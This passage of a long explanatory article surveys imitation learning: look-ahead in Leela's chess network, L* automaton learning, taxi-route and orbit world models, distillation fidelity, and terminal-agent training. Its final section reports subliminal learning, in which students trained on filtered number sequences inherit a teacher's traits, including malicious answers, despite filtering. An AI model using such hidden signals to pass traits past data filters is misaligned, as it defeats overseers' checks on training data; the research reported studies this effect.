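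*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) addressed that gap with 609 puzzles in which Leela's network gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other line, as one would expect if it compared the consequences of both. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak ones from the seventh. The same head, L12H12, was involved in these longer-range effects.

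However, the mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. L12H12 was most important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight sacrifice, and it mattered more if the line ended in checkmate. In puzzles where the first three moves all landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

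The network also differs from a search in how it handles the opponent's moves. A probe could read these moves from the network, but interventions on their squares had little direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Still, a search has to consider replies that would refute a move, and nobody has shown that the network does this in a comparable way.

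So the network seems to use information about later moves to choose the current one, as its supervisor does. But it can't carry out the supervisor's whole procedure, because the search that generates training targets typically makes over 800 visits in puzzles of this kind, while the network makes only one pass through 15 layers.

### Solutions that disappear

A network that looks ahead can still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move that Leela's network would choose if its processing stopped at an earlier layer, by removing what the later layers add and passing the result to the usual policy output. The moves from the middle layers were weak, with a rating of about 1,000 to 1,100 in the team's tournament. The rating rose to 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the final output.

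In some puzzles, though, an earlier layer gave the correct solution and the final output did not. The team calls these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using much the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues. The team also required the network to find the rest of the solution after being given the first move. About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

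With so many layers, one might give the right answer by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and cutting the single link in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the solution by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. A probe found the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. The network therefore still looks ahead in these puzzles, though perhaps a little less clearly.

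This look-ahead probably only partly explains the correct moves in earlier layers. The team selected forgotten puzzles where the look-ahead was detectable and the solution was the top move at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the link stopped the solution from being the top move in 29.9% of these. In the rest, the solution stayed on top, so something else must have supported it, possibly other look-ahead heads or simpler heuristics such as favoring checks.

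The network might have been copying a mistake in its supervisor. The team tested this by running the search from Leela's training on every puzzle, with the original settings:

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 8,648 | 23,601 |
| Search's most visited move is the solution | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Median probability of the solution, second-to-last layer | 0.262 | 0.469 |
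| Median probability of the solution, final output | 0.159 | 0.795 |
| Second-to-last layer is closer to the search's result | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The supervisor would have given the right answer almost every time, so these are failures of imitation. In the table, the final layer makes the match with the search worse on most forgotten puzzles but much better on solved ones. It also adds about 600 rating points in ordinary play. This suggests that training leaves the failures in place because it reduces the average error, and positions like the forgotten puzzles are too rare to affect that average much. The networks trained on welfare cases neglected the age condition for a similar reason.

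### Steering against safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. To test this, they borrowed terms from the hand-written evaluation in an older version of Stockfish, such as one for the opponent's threats. They calculated how much each legal move would improve a term, then averaged these changes, weighted by the network's move probabilities. For the opponent's threats, a high average means that the network gives more probability to moves that reduce them. This average rose from the middle layers to the output, while the average for making threats fell.

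The team then used positions from ordinary games to find the direction in the network's internal numbers that increases the preference for reducing threats. They shifted the numbers the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. With this one fixed change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the team had used to choose the change. On a separate general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 it had previously missed and failed on 129 it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

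This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures, but we can't take 71.7% as the share of puzzles in which the change just uncovered a hidden answer. In the general set, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggression, and the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles. Making a network more aggressive will therefore help it solve some of them whatever its earlier layers contained.

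Two further results favour the team's explanation. Three of the four safety terms they tested worked better as steering directions than their association with captures, checks and sacrifices would predict. When the team applied a similar change as early as layer 2, most of the improvement still appeared in the final layer, as if the change had mainly weakened whatever normally suppresses the solution there. But the team can't explain in detail how the network represents safety, and the Stockfish terms are only a stand-in for that representation.

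### Whether the network knows a forgotten solution

The network plays the wrong move in a forgotten puzzle, but its internal computation contains at least part of the solution. In one mate in two, the network gave the winning move a probability of only 5.8%, and cutting the link in L12H12 reduced this to 1.0%. The look-ahead was raising the winning move's probability, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

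Finding the correct move in an earlier layer does not establish that the network knew the answer and then discarded it. The researchers recognise the move because they already have the solution. The earlier layers also produce many bad moves, and nothing in the experiments shows that the network marks the good ones as more reliable. Always using the second-to-last layer's move would recover the correct first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles but lose it in 23.3% of the solved ones, and the network would play much worse in general.

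The network's value output gives a better reason to credit it with some knowledge. Sandmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the positions after the correct move and after the move ranked highest by the network's policy output. It rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. So the network can usually identify the better of the two moves once each has been played, even though its policy output chooses the worse one. Leela's search can use these evaluations without being given the solution, because it already tries moves and evaluates the resulting positions. When limited to eight positions, the full engine finds the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it does so in 99.1%.

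## State machines, street routes and planetary orbits

Nobody could list all the positions that a chess engine's search distinguishes. A finite-state machine is a much simpler supervisor, so researchers can say exactly what its imitator has to learn, and one method is guaranteed to learn it.

### A machine with three states

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and its current state is its only memory. It reads inputs one at a time, and each input, together with the current state, determines the next state.

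Suppose a café gives away every third coffee. The supervisor is the till. It receives a customer's purchases so far, c for coffee and t for tea, and answers whether the next coffee is free. Three states are enough:

| State | Next coffee free? | After a coffee | After a tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | go to 1 | stay in 0 |
| 1 | no | go to 2 | stay in 1 |
| 2 | yes | go to 0 | stay in 2 |

The machine starts in state 0. Given the history "ctc", it moves to state 1 on the first "c", stays there on the "t", and moves to state 2 on the second "c", where the answer is "yes".

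The till answers "no" in both state 0 and state 1, so that answer doesn't reveal which of the two it is in. After one more coffee, it answers "no" if it was in state 0 and "yes" if it was in state 1. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, defines states by this kind of test. Two histories lead to the same state of the smallest possible machine exactly when every continuation gives the same answer after both.

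If two histories lead to the same state, the machine behaves identically from then on, so no continuation can separate them. Suppose we group together all histories that no continuation separates. If we add the same purchase to two histories in a group, the longer histories also share a group. This is because if some continuation separated them, the purchase followed by that continuation would separate the shorter ones. The groups can therefore serve as the states of a machine. A machine with fewer states would put two separable histories in the same state and get one of them wrong.

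### Learning the machine by asking questions

Angluin's L∗ algorithm, presented in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), recovers the smallest machine exactly. The learner can ask for the supervisor's answer to any history. It can also propose a whole machine, which a teacher either confirms or answers with a counterexample, a history on which the proposed machine is wrong.

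The learner keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation, and treats histories with identical rows as the same state. For the café, it works like this:

1. The learner asks about the empty history, c and t. All three answers are "no", so it proposes a machine with one state that always answers "no".
2. The teacher returns the counterexample cc, after which the next coffee is free. The learner adds c and cc to its histories.
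3. The empty history and c both have the answer "no", so they look like the same state. But after one more coffee the answers are "no" and "yes". The learner adds "one more coffee" as a column to separate them.
4. It fills in the table, including the histories that are one purchase longer:

| History | Answer now | Answer after one more coffee |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| c | no | yes |
| cc | yes | no |
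| t | no | no |
| ct | no | yes |
| ccc | no | no |
| cct | yes | no |

5. The first three rows all differ, so they become the states. The other four rows show where the remaining purchases lead. For example, ccc has the same row as the empty history, so a third coffee returns the machine to its start. The learner proposes this machine and the teacher confirms it.

The learner needed the answers to 11 histories and one counterexample. In general, each counterexample makes the learner add at least one state. It only separates histories that really differ, so it never builds more states than the smallest correct machine has. *L∗ Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a later version whose running time is polynomial in the number of states. The method depends on the match between states and groups of histories. Fisman notes in *Inferring Regular Languages and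 ω-Languages* that this dependence also makes the method difficult to extend to other kinds of machine.

An ordinary imitator can't choose its examples. If most customers buy at most one coffee, nearly every answer in the café's records is "no", and an imitator that always answers "no" will score well. When Angluin's learner proposes that rule, the teacher corrects it by giving it a history for which the answer is "yes".

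The teacher's confirmation also gives the learner more information than any list of answers could, because a till that changed its rule after 1,000 coffees would give the same answers to all shorter histories as one that never changed. The learner could do without a teacher if it had an upper limit on the supervisor's number of states. If two machines with m and n states ever give different answers, they do so within m + n − 2 inputs. For a till with at most ten states, the learner can therefore check its three-state proposal by testing all 4,095 histories of up to 11 purchases.

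Without such a limit, it could try the proposal on random histories. A proposed machine that is wrong on 1% of them has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 tests. But passing shows only that the proposal is probably right on most histories of the usual kind, which is still imitation. Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1987) compares the two standards.

L∗ can identify the till's input-output function exactly without showing how the till is built. The till might keep a running total and divide by three, or it might have six states and treat the second and fifth coffees alike. L∗ returns the same three-state machine in either case. Researchers have, however, used queries to recover the weights of some neural networks.

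### Taxi routes in Manhattan

The Myhill–Nerode theorem also provides a way to test imitators that didn't choose the examples they learned from. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses it to test transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Programs generated taxi routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW", and the network learned to predict the next turn. The right continuations depend on where the taxi is and where it is going, so the corresponding state machine has 4,580² + 1 states, or about 21 million.

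One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three did very well on the usual tests. The next turn they ranked highest was legal almost every time, and a probe found the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

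Legal next moves can be weak evidence that a model tracks the board, though. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because a column only becomes illegal when it is full. Most positions differ only in which long sequences of moves they allow.

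The team therefore tested longer continuations in two ways. In the merging test, two different routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both, where accepting means giving every turn a probability above 1%. In the separating test, the routes lead to different states, and the network should accept the continuations that are legal from only one of them in the right place. The team also replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, as if the driver had met a detour:

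| Training routes | Merging test | Separating test (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Detour on 1% of turns | Detour on 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

The shortest routes average about 40 turns, so with a detour on 1% of turns, roughly a third of the routes would contain at least one. The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that the network failed on most of those routes. Its training routes never left the shortest path, so they included no examples of getting back on course. The cloned pilots and the switch-pushing robot had the same problem.

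The network trained on routes with altered street lengths did no better than the one trained on plain shortest routes, although it was much larger and had 14 times as much training data of a similar kind. The random walks took far more varied paths across the map.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. The team then added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these altered routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were not just random. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

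### An accurate map and a weak sense of position

That conclusion is an inference from wrong routes to a wrong internal map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk network and found that its map was largely correct.

For each intersection, researchers averaged the network's internal activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a pattern specific to that intersection. On new rides, the patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used these patterns, the researchers took a taxi one turn from its destination and replaced the pattern for its intersection with the pattern for another, from which a different turn led to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that was correct from the other intersection.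 When the replacement pattern came from a random intersection, the network chose that turn in 8% of trials.

The network also represented streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's pattern into the network and then input a turn, the pattern of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93.3%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to errors in the network's estimate of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small number of dimensions, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, noise can make another intersection's pattern the strongest, and the network may then choose a turn that exists there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakened most when a ride had lasted at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such positions made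 up 5.4% of positions in the map-drawing test but only 0.1% on rides like the training routes.

The team tested this explanation by adding the correct position pattern after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two thirds of the bad rides. The effect was smaller on the other tests. The merging score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%, leaving most of those failures unexplained. The evidence is clearer that the merging test doesn't measure what it seemed to. The team examined 146 pairs of routes, and the network placed both routes at the correct shared intersection in every pair. The 94 pairs that failed the test did so because of later errors in the continuations.

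Vafa and colleagues were therefore right that the random-walk network had not learned the supervisor's function, since it gave wrong answers on some inputs. But a network can have an accurate map and still give wrong answers if it tracks its position incorrectly. This rebuttal applies only to the random-walk network. In the network trained on shortest routes, the patterns were reliable for 12.7% of intersections, and a probe recovered 23.5% of street connections, compared with 89.2% in the random-walk network.

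The random-walk network also represents the direction of the destination. Removing this "goal compass" left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant places. The supervisor walks at random and doesn't steer toward a destination, so it probably has no counterpart to the compass. The network uses the compass to help predict the turns, since the example gives the destination at the start.

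Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. One of these networks, trained on the same random walks, reached a merging score of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues saw a smaller gain in merging score in a narrower network, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the share of street connections that a probe could recover rose from 82% to 95%.

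### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Astronomers could predict the planets' paths before they understood gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived them from his law of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law. The supervisor was a simulation that used the law to generate 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. A transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers learned to predict the next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems.

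The team then fine-tuned the network to predict forces, meaning they continued its training on a small amount of data for this new task. A system that has learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to do this. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly.

They next fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to summarise its predictions. The correct formula is

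F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

This comparison is somewhat unfair. The comparison model was given the planet's mass, but a network given only positions may have no way to infer it. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. Still, the missing mass can't explain the whole result. The best guess without it would still depend on distance, and in our own solar system each planet's mass is fixed, so the network could have learned it from the examples. The varying formulas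 are better seen as evidence that the predictions followed no simple law than as five laws that the network had learned.

Fine-tuning measures how readily a network can use information for a new task, so it can miss information that is present but hard to use. The test is still informative for very simple supervisors. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on an agent's moves along a line of five positions, a five-state machine. All the networks made only legal moves. The researchers then gave each position a random label and fine-tuned the networks on a few labelled examples. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer scored 0.48 for giving the same label to histories that end at the same position. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a memory from one step to the next, scored 0.78.

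The networks tended to treat states alike if the same moves were legal in them. For example, when the team fine-tuned a network to reconstruct boards in the game Othello, the network often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network grouped intersections in a similar way, although it could still tell them apart. This grouping limited the damage when the network confused two intersections, because a turn that was legal at one was usually legal at the other.

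### Kepler's method or Newton's

How a network receives its data can determine which method it learns. The orbit network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with no indication that neighbouring codes were close together in space. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network had learned the spatial order only approximately. A network that can't measure distances accurately will have trouble calculating a force that depends on them.

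They trained new transformers on a simpler problem, a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the networks would learn to handle their own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions a network could use.

With 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read the force (about 0.999) better than the dimensions of the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the long-memory network continues an ellipse, as Kepler would, and the short-memory network calculates forces, as Newton would.

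Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's law. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The acceleration is proportional to the force, so a network that predicts the next position from the last two has to supply something equivalent to the force. Rearranging the equation gives the force as a simple sum of the network's two inputs and its output, so a probe might recover the force's direction even if no separate step calculates it. The probes for the force's strength are better evidence of such a step, because strength is not a simple sum of the coordinates. The team did not test the supposed force with an intervention.

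The long-memory network made more accurate predictions, even though the other network's procedure seems closer to that of the supervisor, a simulation that works step by step from forces. The two methods agree on undisturbed orbits, but Liu and colleagues speculate that only Newton's would carry over to very different situations.

### How much experience fixes a rule

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) proposes a way to calculate how much experience a learner needs. It defines a situation as everything the learner's next action depends on. For a given procedure, N* is the input length by which every situation has occurred at least once.

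A learner could reverse a string of 0s and 1s by storing each symbol with its position, but if it trained on strings of 40 symbols, a string of 41 would contain a position absent from its training. He and Wu's machine avoids this with a kind of counter, which they call a clock. As the machine reads the string 100, the clock moves forward through three settings and the machine records a symbol at each. To answer, it looks up the symbol recorded at the current setting, moves the clock back one and repeats, which gives 001. The part that learns is a small recurrent network, which moves the clock but doesn't receive its setting as input. It receives only the current symbol and the record looked up, and it distinguishes reading from answering. That makes eight possible situations, all of which occur in strings of up to two symbols, so N* = 2. For binary addition, which involves carries, N* is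 9.

If the maximum training length is below N*, some situation is missing from the examples, so they don't determine what the learner should do there. He and Wu trained the machine on six tasks with maximum lengths of 3, 5, 10 and 20, three times each. All 72 runs learned their training lengths, but none of the 21 with a maximum length below N* averaged the required 99% on lengths 41 to 500.

The threshold seems to measure more than the amount of training. Machines trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols could reverse strings of any length their clocks covered, and with larger clocks they reversed a million symbols without error. But machines learning modular arithmetic, for which N* is 15, failed even after training on lengths up to ten. However, the tasks also differ in other ways, and N* depends on the procedure rather than the task, so a learner that found a different procedure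 could have a different threshold.

Training up to length N* wasn't always enough. One task, which moves every second symbol to the front, has an N* of 5, but not all runs succeeded until the training length was 20. Training on addition up to length ten produced a rule that matched addition on the training sums but differed on longer ones. He and Wu compare this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. At length 20 the machines were nearly right, scoring 97.5% to 99.1%.

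All 72 runs used He and Wu's own machine, so the result is not evidence of a threshold for networks in general. They trained LSTMs and transformers only on lengths 1 to 40. Nineteen LSTM runs and 19 transformer runs learned those lengths. Twelve of those LSTM runs also succeeded on longer inputs, all on tasks that a finite-state machine can solve, but none of the transformer runs did. According to the theory, a learner that responds to position has no N*, because each new length brings new situations.

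One of their experiments supports this explanation. They gave the clock machine an extra input that counted the steps, then checked on short strings whether changing the count changed its answers. On string reversal, changing the count almost never changed the answers, and the machines remained exact at length 500. On modular arithmetic, it changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and accuracy at length 500 fell to between 29% and 67%. The test needs only short strings but can help predict failures on long ones.

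The machine's design also restricts what it can learn. Sorting a string with k kinds of symbol in this format requires k − 1 separate counts, and machines with fewer than k − 1 clocks failed to learn even the training lengths. L∗ assumes less, only that its supervisor has finitely many states, but compensates by choosing its questions. The taxi network could not choose its examples, and its design let it respond to almost anything in a ride of up to 99 turns. Its examples included very few long rides that were still far from their destination. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding more of these rides to the training data, which would test whether better coverage alone can prevent the errors.

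## Networks trained on the outputs of other networks

If the supervisor is itself a neural network, researchers can look inside both the supervisor and the imitator. They can also learn more from each question, because a network gives a probability to every possible answer as well as choosing one. Researchers call training on these outputs distillation. They call the supervisor the teacher and the imitator the student. Developers use distillation mostly to make a small model perform almost as well as a large one.

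### Hard and soft labels

A hard label is the teacher's chosen answer, and a soft label is the probability the teacher gives to each possible answer. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) illustrates the difference with a car at a crossroads. The hard label is "turn right", while the soft label might be an 80% chance of right and a 20% chance of left.

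Suppose a teacher sorts photos into cats, dogs and trucks, and gives one photo the scores 6, 4 and 0. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 |
| Soft label, temperature 4 | 0.547 | 0.331 | 0.122 |

A photo of a cat sitting on a truck might get scores of 6 for cat, 0 for dog and 4 for truck. Its hard label would be the same as the earlier photo's, but its soft label would have the dog and truck probabilities swapped. A student can also work out the differences between the teacher's scores from a soft label. For the earlier photo, for example, ln(0.879/0.119) is 2, the difference between the cat and dog scores.

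The extra information in a soft label changes what the student learns from a single photo. Training moves the student's score for each class in proportion to the label's probability for that class minus the student's. Suppose the photo shows a cat and the student starts with a probability of 1/3 each for cat, dog and truck. The hard label pushes the dog and truck scores down equally, by 0.333. The soft label pushes dog down by 0.214 and truck by 0.331, so the student also learns that this cat looks more like a dog than a truck.

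The network divides its scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the truck's probability is so small that it hardly affects training. Raising the temperature to 4 makes that probability large enough to matter.

### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

Each soft label carries so much information that a student trained on them might become a near-perfect copy of its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this by training students only on soft labels and measuring their fidelity separately from their accuracy.

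A small teacher network learned to classify handwritten digits from 200 images and was right about 85% of the time. A student network of the same design, trained on the teacher's answers to a much larger collection of images, agreed with the teacher on over 99% of new images, so it must have repeated nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

The team then tried ResNet-56, a larger network, on small photos in 100 categories. The student agreed with a teacher of the same design on fewer than 80% of new photos, even when it also trained on 50,000 synthetic images. With less training data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so it must have disagreed with the teacher on some photos.

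A student may agree with its teacher on 80% of cases while copying little from it, because two unrelated networks that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of cases. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained other students on a different teacher, and found that these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

The team considered several causes:

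- *The student is too small.* This can't be the main cause, because the student had the same design as the teacher. When the teacher was a group of networks, enlarging the student barely helped.
- *The problem is specific to one design or data set.* The team found similar results with another type of image network, a larger photo collection and film reviews.
- *The examples don't determine the teacher's function.* More varied images raised agreement only slightly, to 86% at best. Fresh photos that the teacher hadn't trained on gave about 85%.
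- *Training fails to find a good copy.* A smaller network, ResNet-20, often disagreed with its teacher even on its own training photos. It reached 79% agreement after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000.

The last cause was the most important. The student's function did not fit the examples, unlike the neuron trained on A and B, whose examples fitted several rules equally well. A perfect solution existed, because the student could have had the teacher's weights. When the team started the student from a blend of 37.5% of the teacher's final weights and 62.5% random ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement. With 25% or less of the teacher's weights, training settled on a different and worse solution.

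Starting the student from the weights the teacher had before training made almost no difference to agreement, which was 77.1% with this change and 77.2% without it. The networks' internal activity was perhaps slightly more similar with shared starting weights.

Later studies disagree somewhat about whether fidelity is useful. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity never reached 100%, but students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation on small data sets. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilled language models agree with their teachers more than ordinarily fine-tuned ones do, but that this agreement correlates only weakly with performance. The two results are hard to compare because the language-model study measured how similar the responses were in wording and meaning, not how often the final answers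 matched.

### The teacher that was hardest to imitate

A language model's output can contain the steps of its work as well as the answer. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, studied models that complete computer tasks by typing commands. They collected 8,100 successful attempts from each of four teachers, on the same tasks, and trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on the transcripts. The last three columns below show the larger student's final training loss and both students' success rates on a separate benchmark:

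| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns | Training loss | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 0.063 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 0.070 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 0.063 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 0.183 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

DeepSeek was the weakest at the tasks and the hardest to imitate, but the networks trained on its outputs did best. Yang and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek inspects files more often. In its transcripts, 13.4% of actions followed a look at the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5% for Claude.

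To test this, the team stopped training the student to produce turns that only inspected something, but left those turns visible in the transcript. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Because this also removed about 40% of the turns the student learned from, they ran a fairer test that removed equal numbers of different turns. The student scored about 17% without half of the relevant inspections, compared with 19.7% without the same number of less relevant ones. The team also told Claude to inspect files thoroughly before changing anything. Training on the new transcripts raised the larger student's score from 15.4% to 19.5%, with the same teacher and tasks.

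Training loss measures how much probability the student assigns to the teacher's exact words, so even a perfect student will have a high loss if the teacher's wording varies from one attempt to the next. DeepSeek's high training loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the student copied it badly. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to how much DeepSeek's habits differ from Qwen's, and the two explanations could both be true.

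The larger student also scored 16.1% after training on just 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts, slightly more than after 8,100 of Claude's successes. The failed attempts didn't contain a correct final result, so the useful part was probably the way of working. The smaller student scored only 3.5%. Counting how often the students inspect files would test more directly whether they had picked up the habit.

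### Owls in number sequences

A student can also acquire a trait that nobody can see in the teacher's text. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues released their work on this as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They call the effect subliminal learning. Their best-known experiment has four steps:

1. Tell GPT-4.1 that it loves owls. This is the teacher.
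2. Have the teacher continue sequences of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to owls.
3. Fine-tune another copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers, without telling it about owls.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. The same method can transmit worse traits. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* describes teachers that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on their number sequences became more likely to do so too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

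Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filter missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replies that even the model that produced the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones are associated with a trait. The effect appeared only when the teacher and student were very similar networks, such as two versions of one base model, which is another reason to doubt Hickok's explanation. If the numbers contained a readable reference to owls, a different language model should pick it up too.

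### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about subliminal learning. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, describe a small experiment with handwritten digits that shows how this learning works. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and some meaningless spare outputs. The teacher learns to read digits. Its spare outputs aren't trained, but they change because they share earlier layers with the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs.

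*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that such students then read digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

The theorem considers one small training step by each network. For a single spare output and one noise image, the argument goes as follows:

1. Both networks start with the same weights. The teacher takes a small step d, which changes its weights in the direction that most reduces its errors on digits.
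2. Let g be the gradient of the spare output. The teacher's step changes its spare output by about g·d, the dot product of g and d.
3. The student's spare output is now wrong by g·d. Training corrects this by moving the student's weights by c(g·d)g, where c is a small positive number.
4. The dot product of the student's step with the teacher's is c(g·d)². A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the direction the teacher took.

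Because d reduces errors on digits, the student's step either reduces them too or leaves them unchanged. With more outputs and images, the result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative either.

Suppose a network has two weights, u and v. Its digit score is u, and its spare output is u + v. Training raises the teacher's u by 1, so the teacher's spare output also rises by 1. A student with the same starting weights can match this by raising both weights by a half, which also raises its digit score by a half. In a student with different starting weights, the spare output might vary as v − u. To raise that output by 1, training would lower u by a half and raise v by a half, so the digit score would fall.

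The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that over repeated steps, the student may stop following the teacher's direction once the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but the student may recover a smaller part of what the teacher learned.

In the replication with an average accuracy of 55%, the student's steps were almost at right angles to the direction that would have helped it most with digits (the average cosine was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). But 78% of the steps pointed slightly towards it, and these small effects probably added up.

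This is consistent with Stanton and colleagues' finding that shared starting weights don't improve fidelity, because their students could learn the photo categories from the labels, whatever weights they started with. In the digit experiment, the student can learn about digits from the spare outputs only if the two networks share a way of encoding digits.

### A trait as a direction in the network

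The theorem doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, because that teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than from a change to its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined smaller language models to find out what the student had acquired. They averaged the teacher's internal activity with an instruction such as "You love cats", and again without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to the activity of a model without the instruction.

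They then compared the student's activity before and after it trained on the teacher's numbers. Training had shifted it in a direction closely aligned with the teacher's vector, whereas training on a neutral teacher's numbers produced almost no alignment. Interventions showed that both directions mattered:

- When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, with the instruction still in place, its students acquired almost none of the trait.
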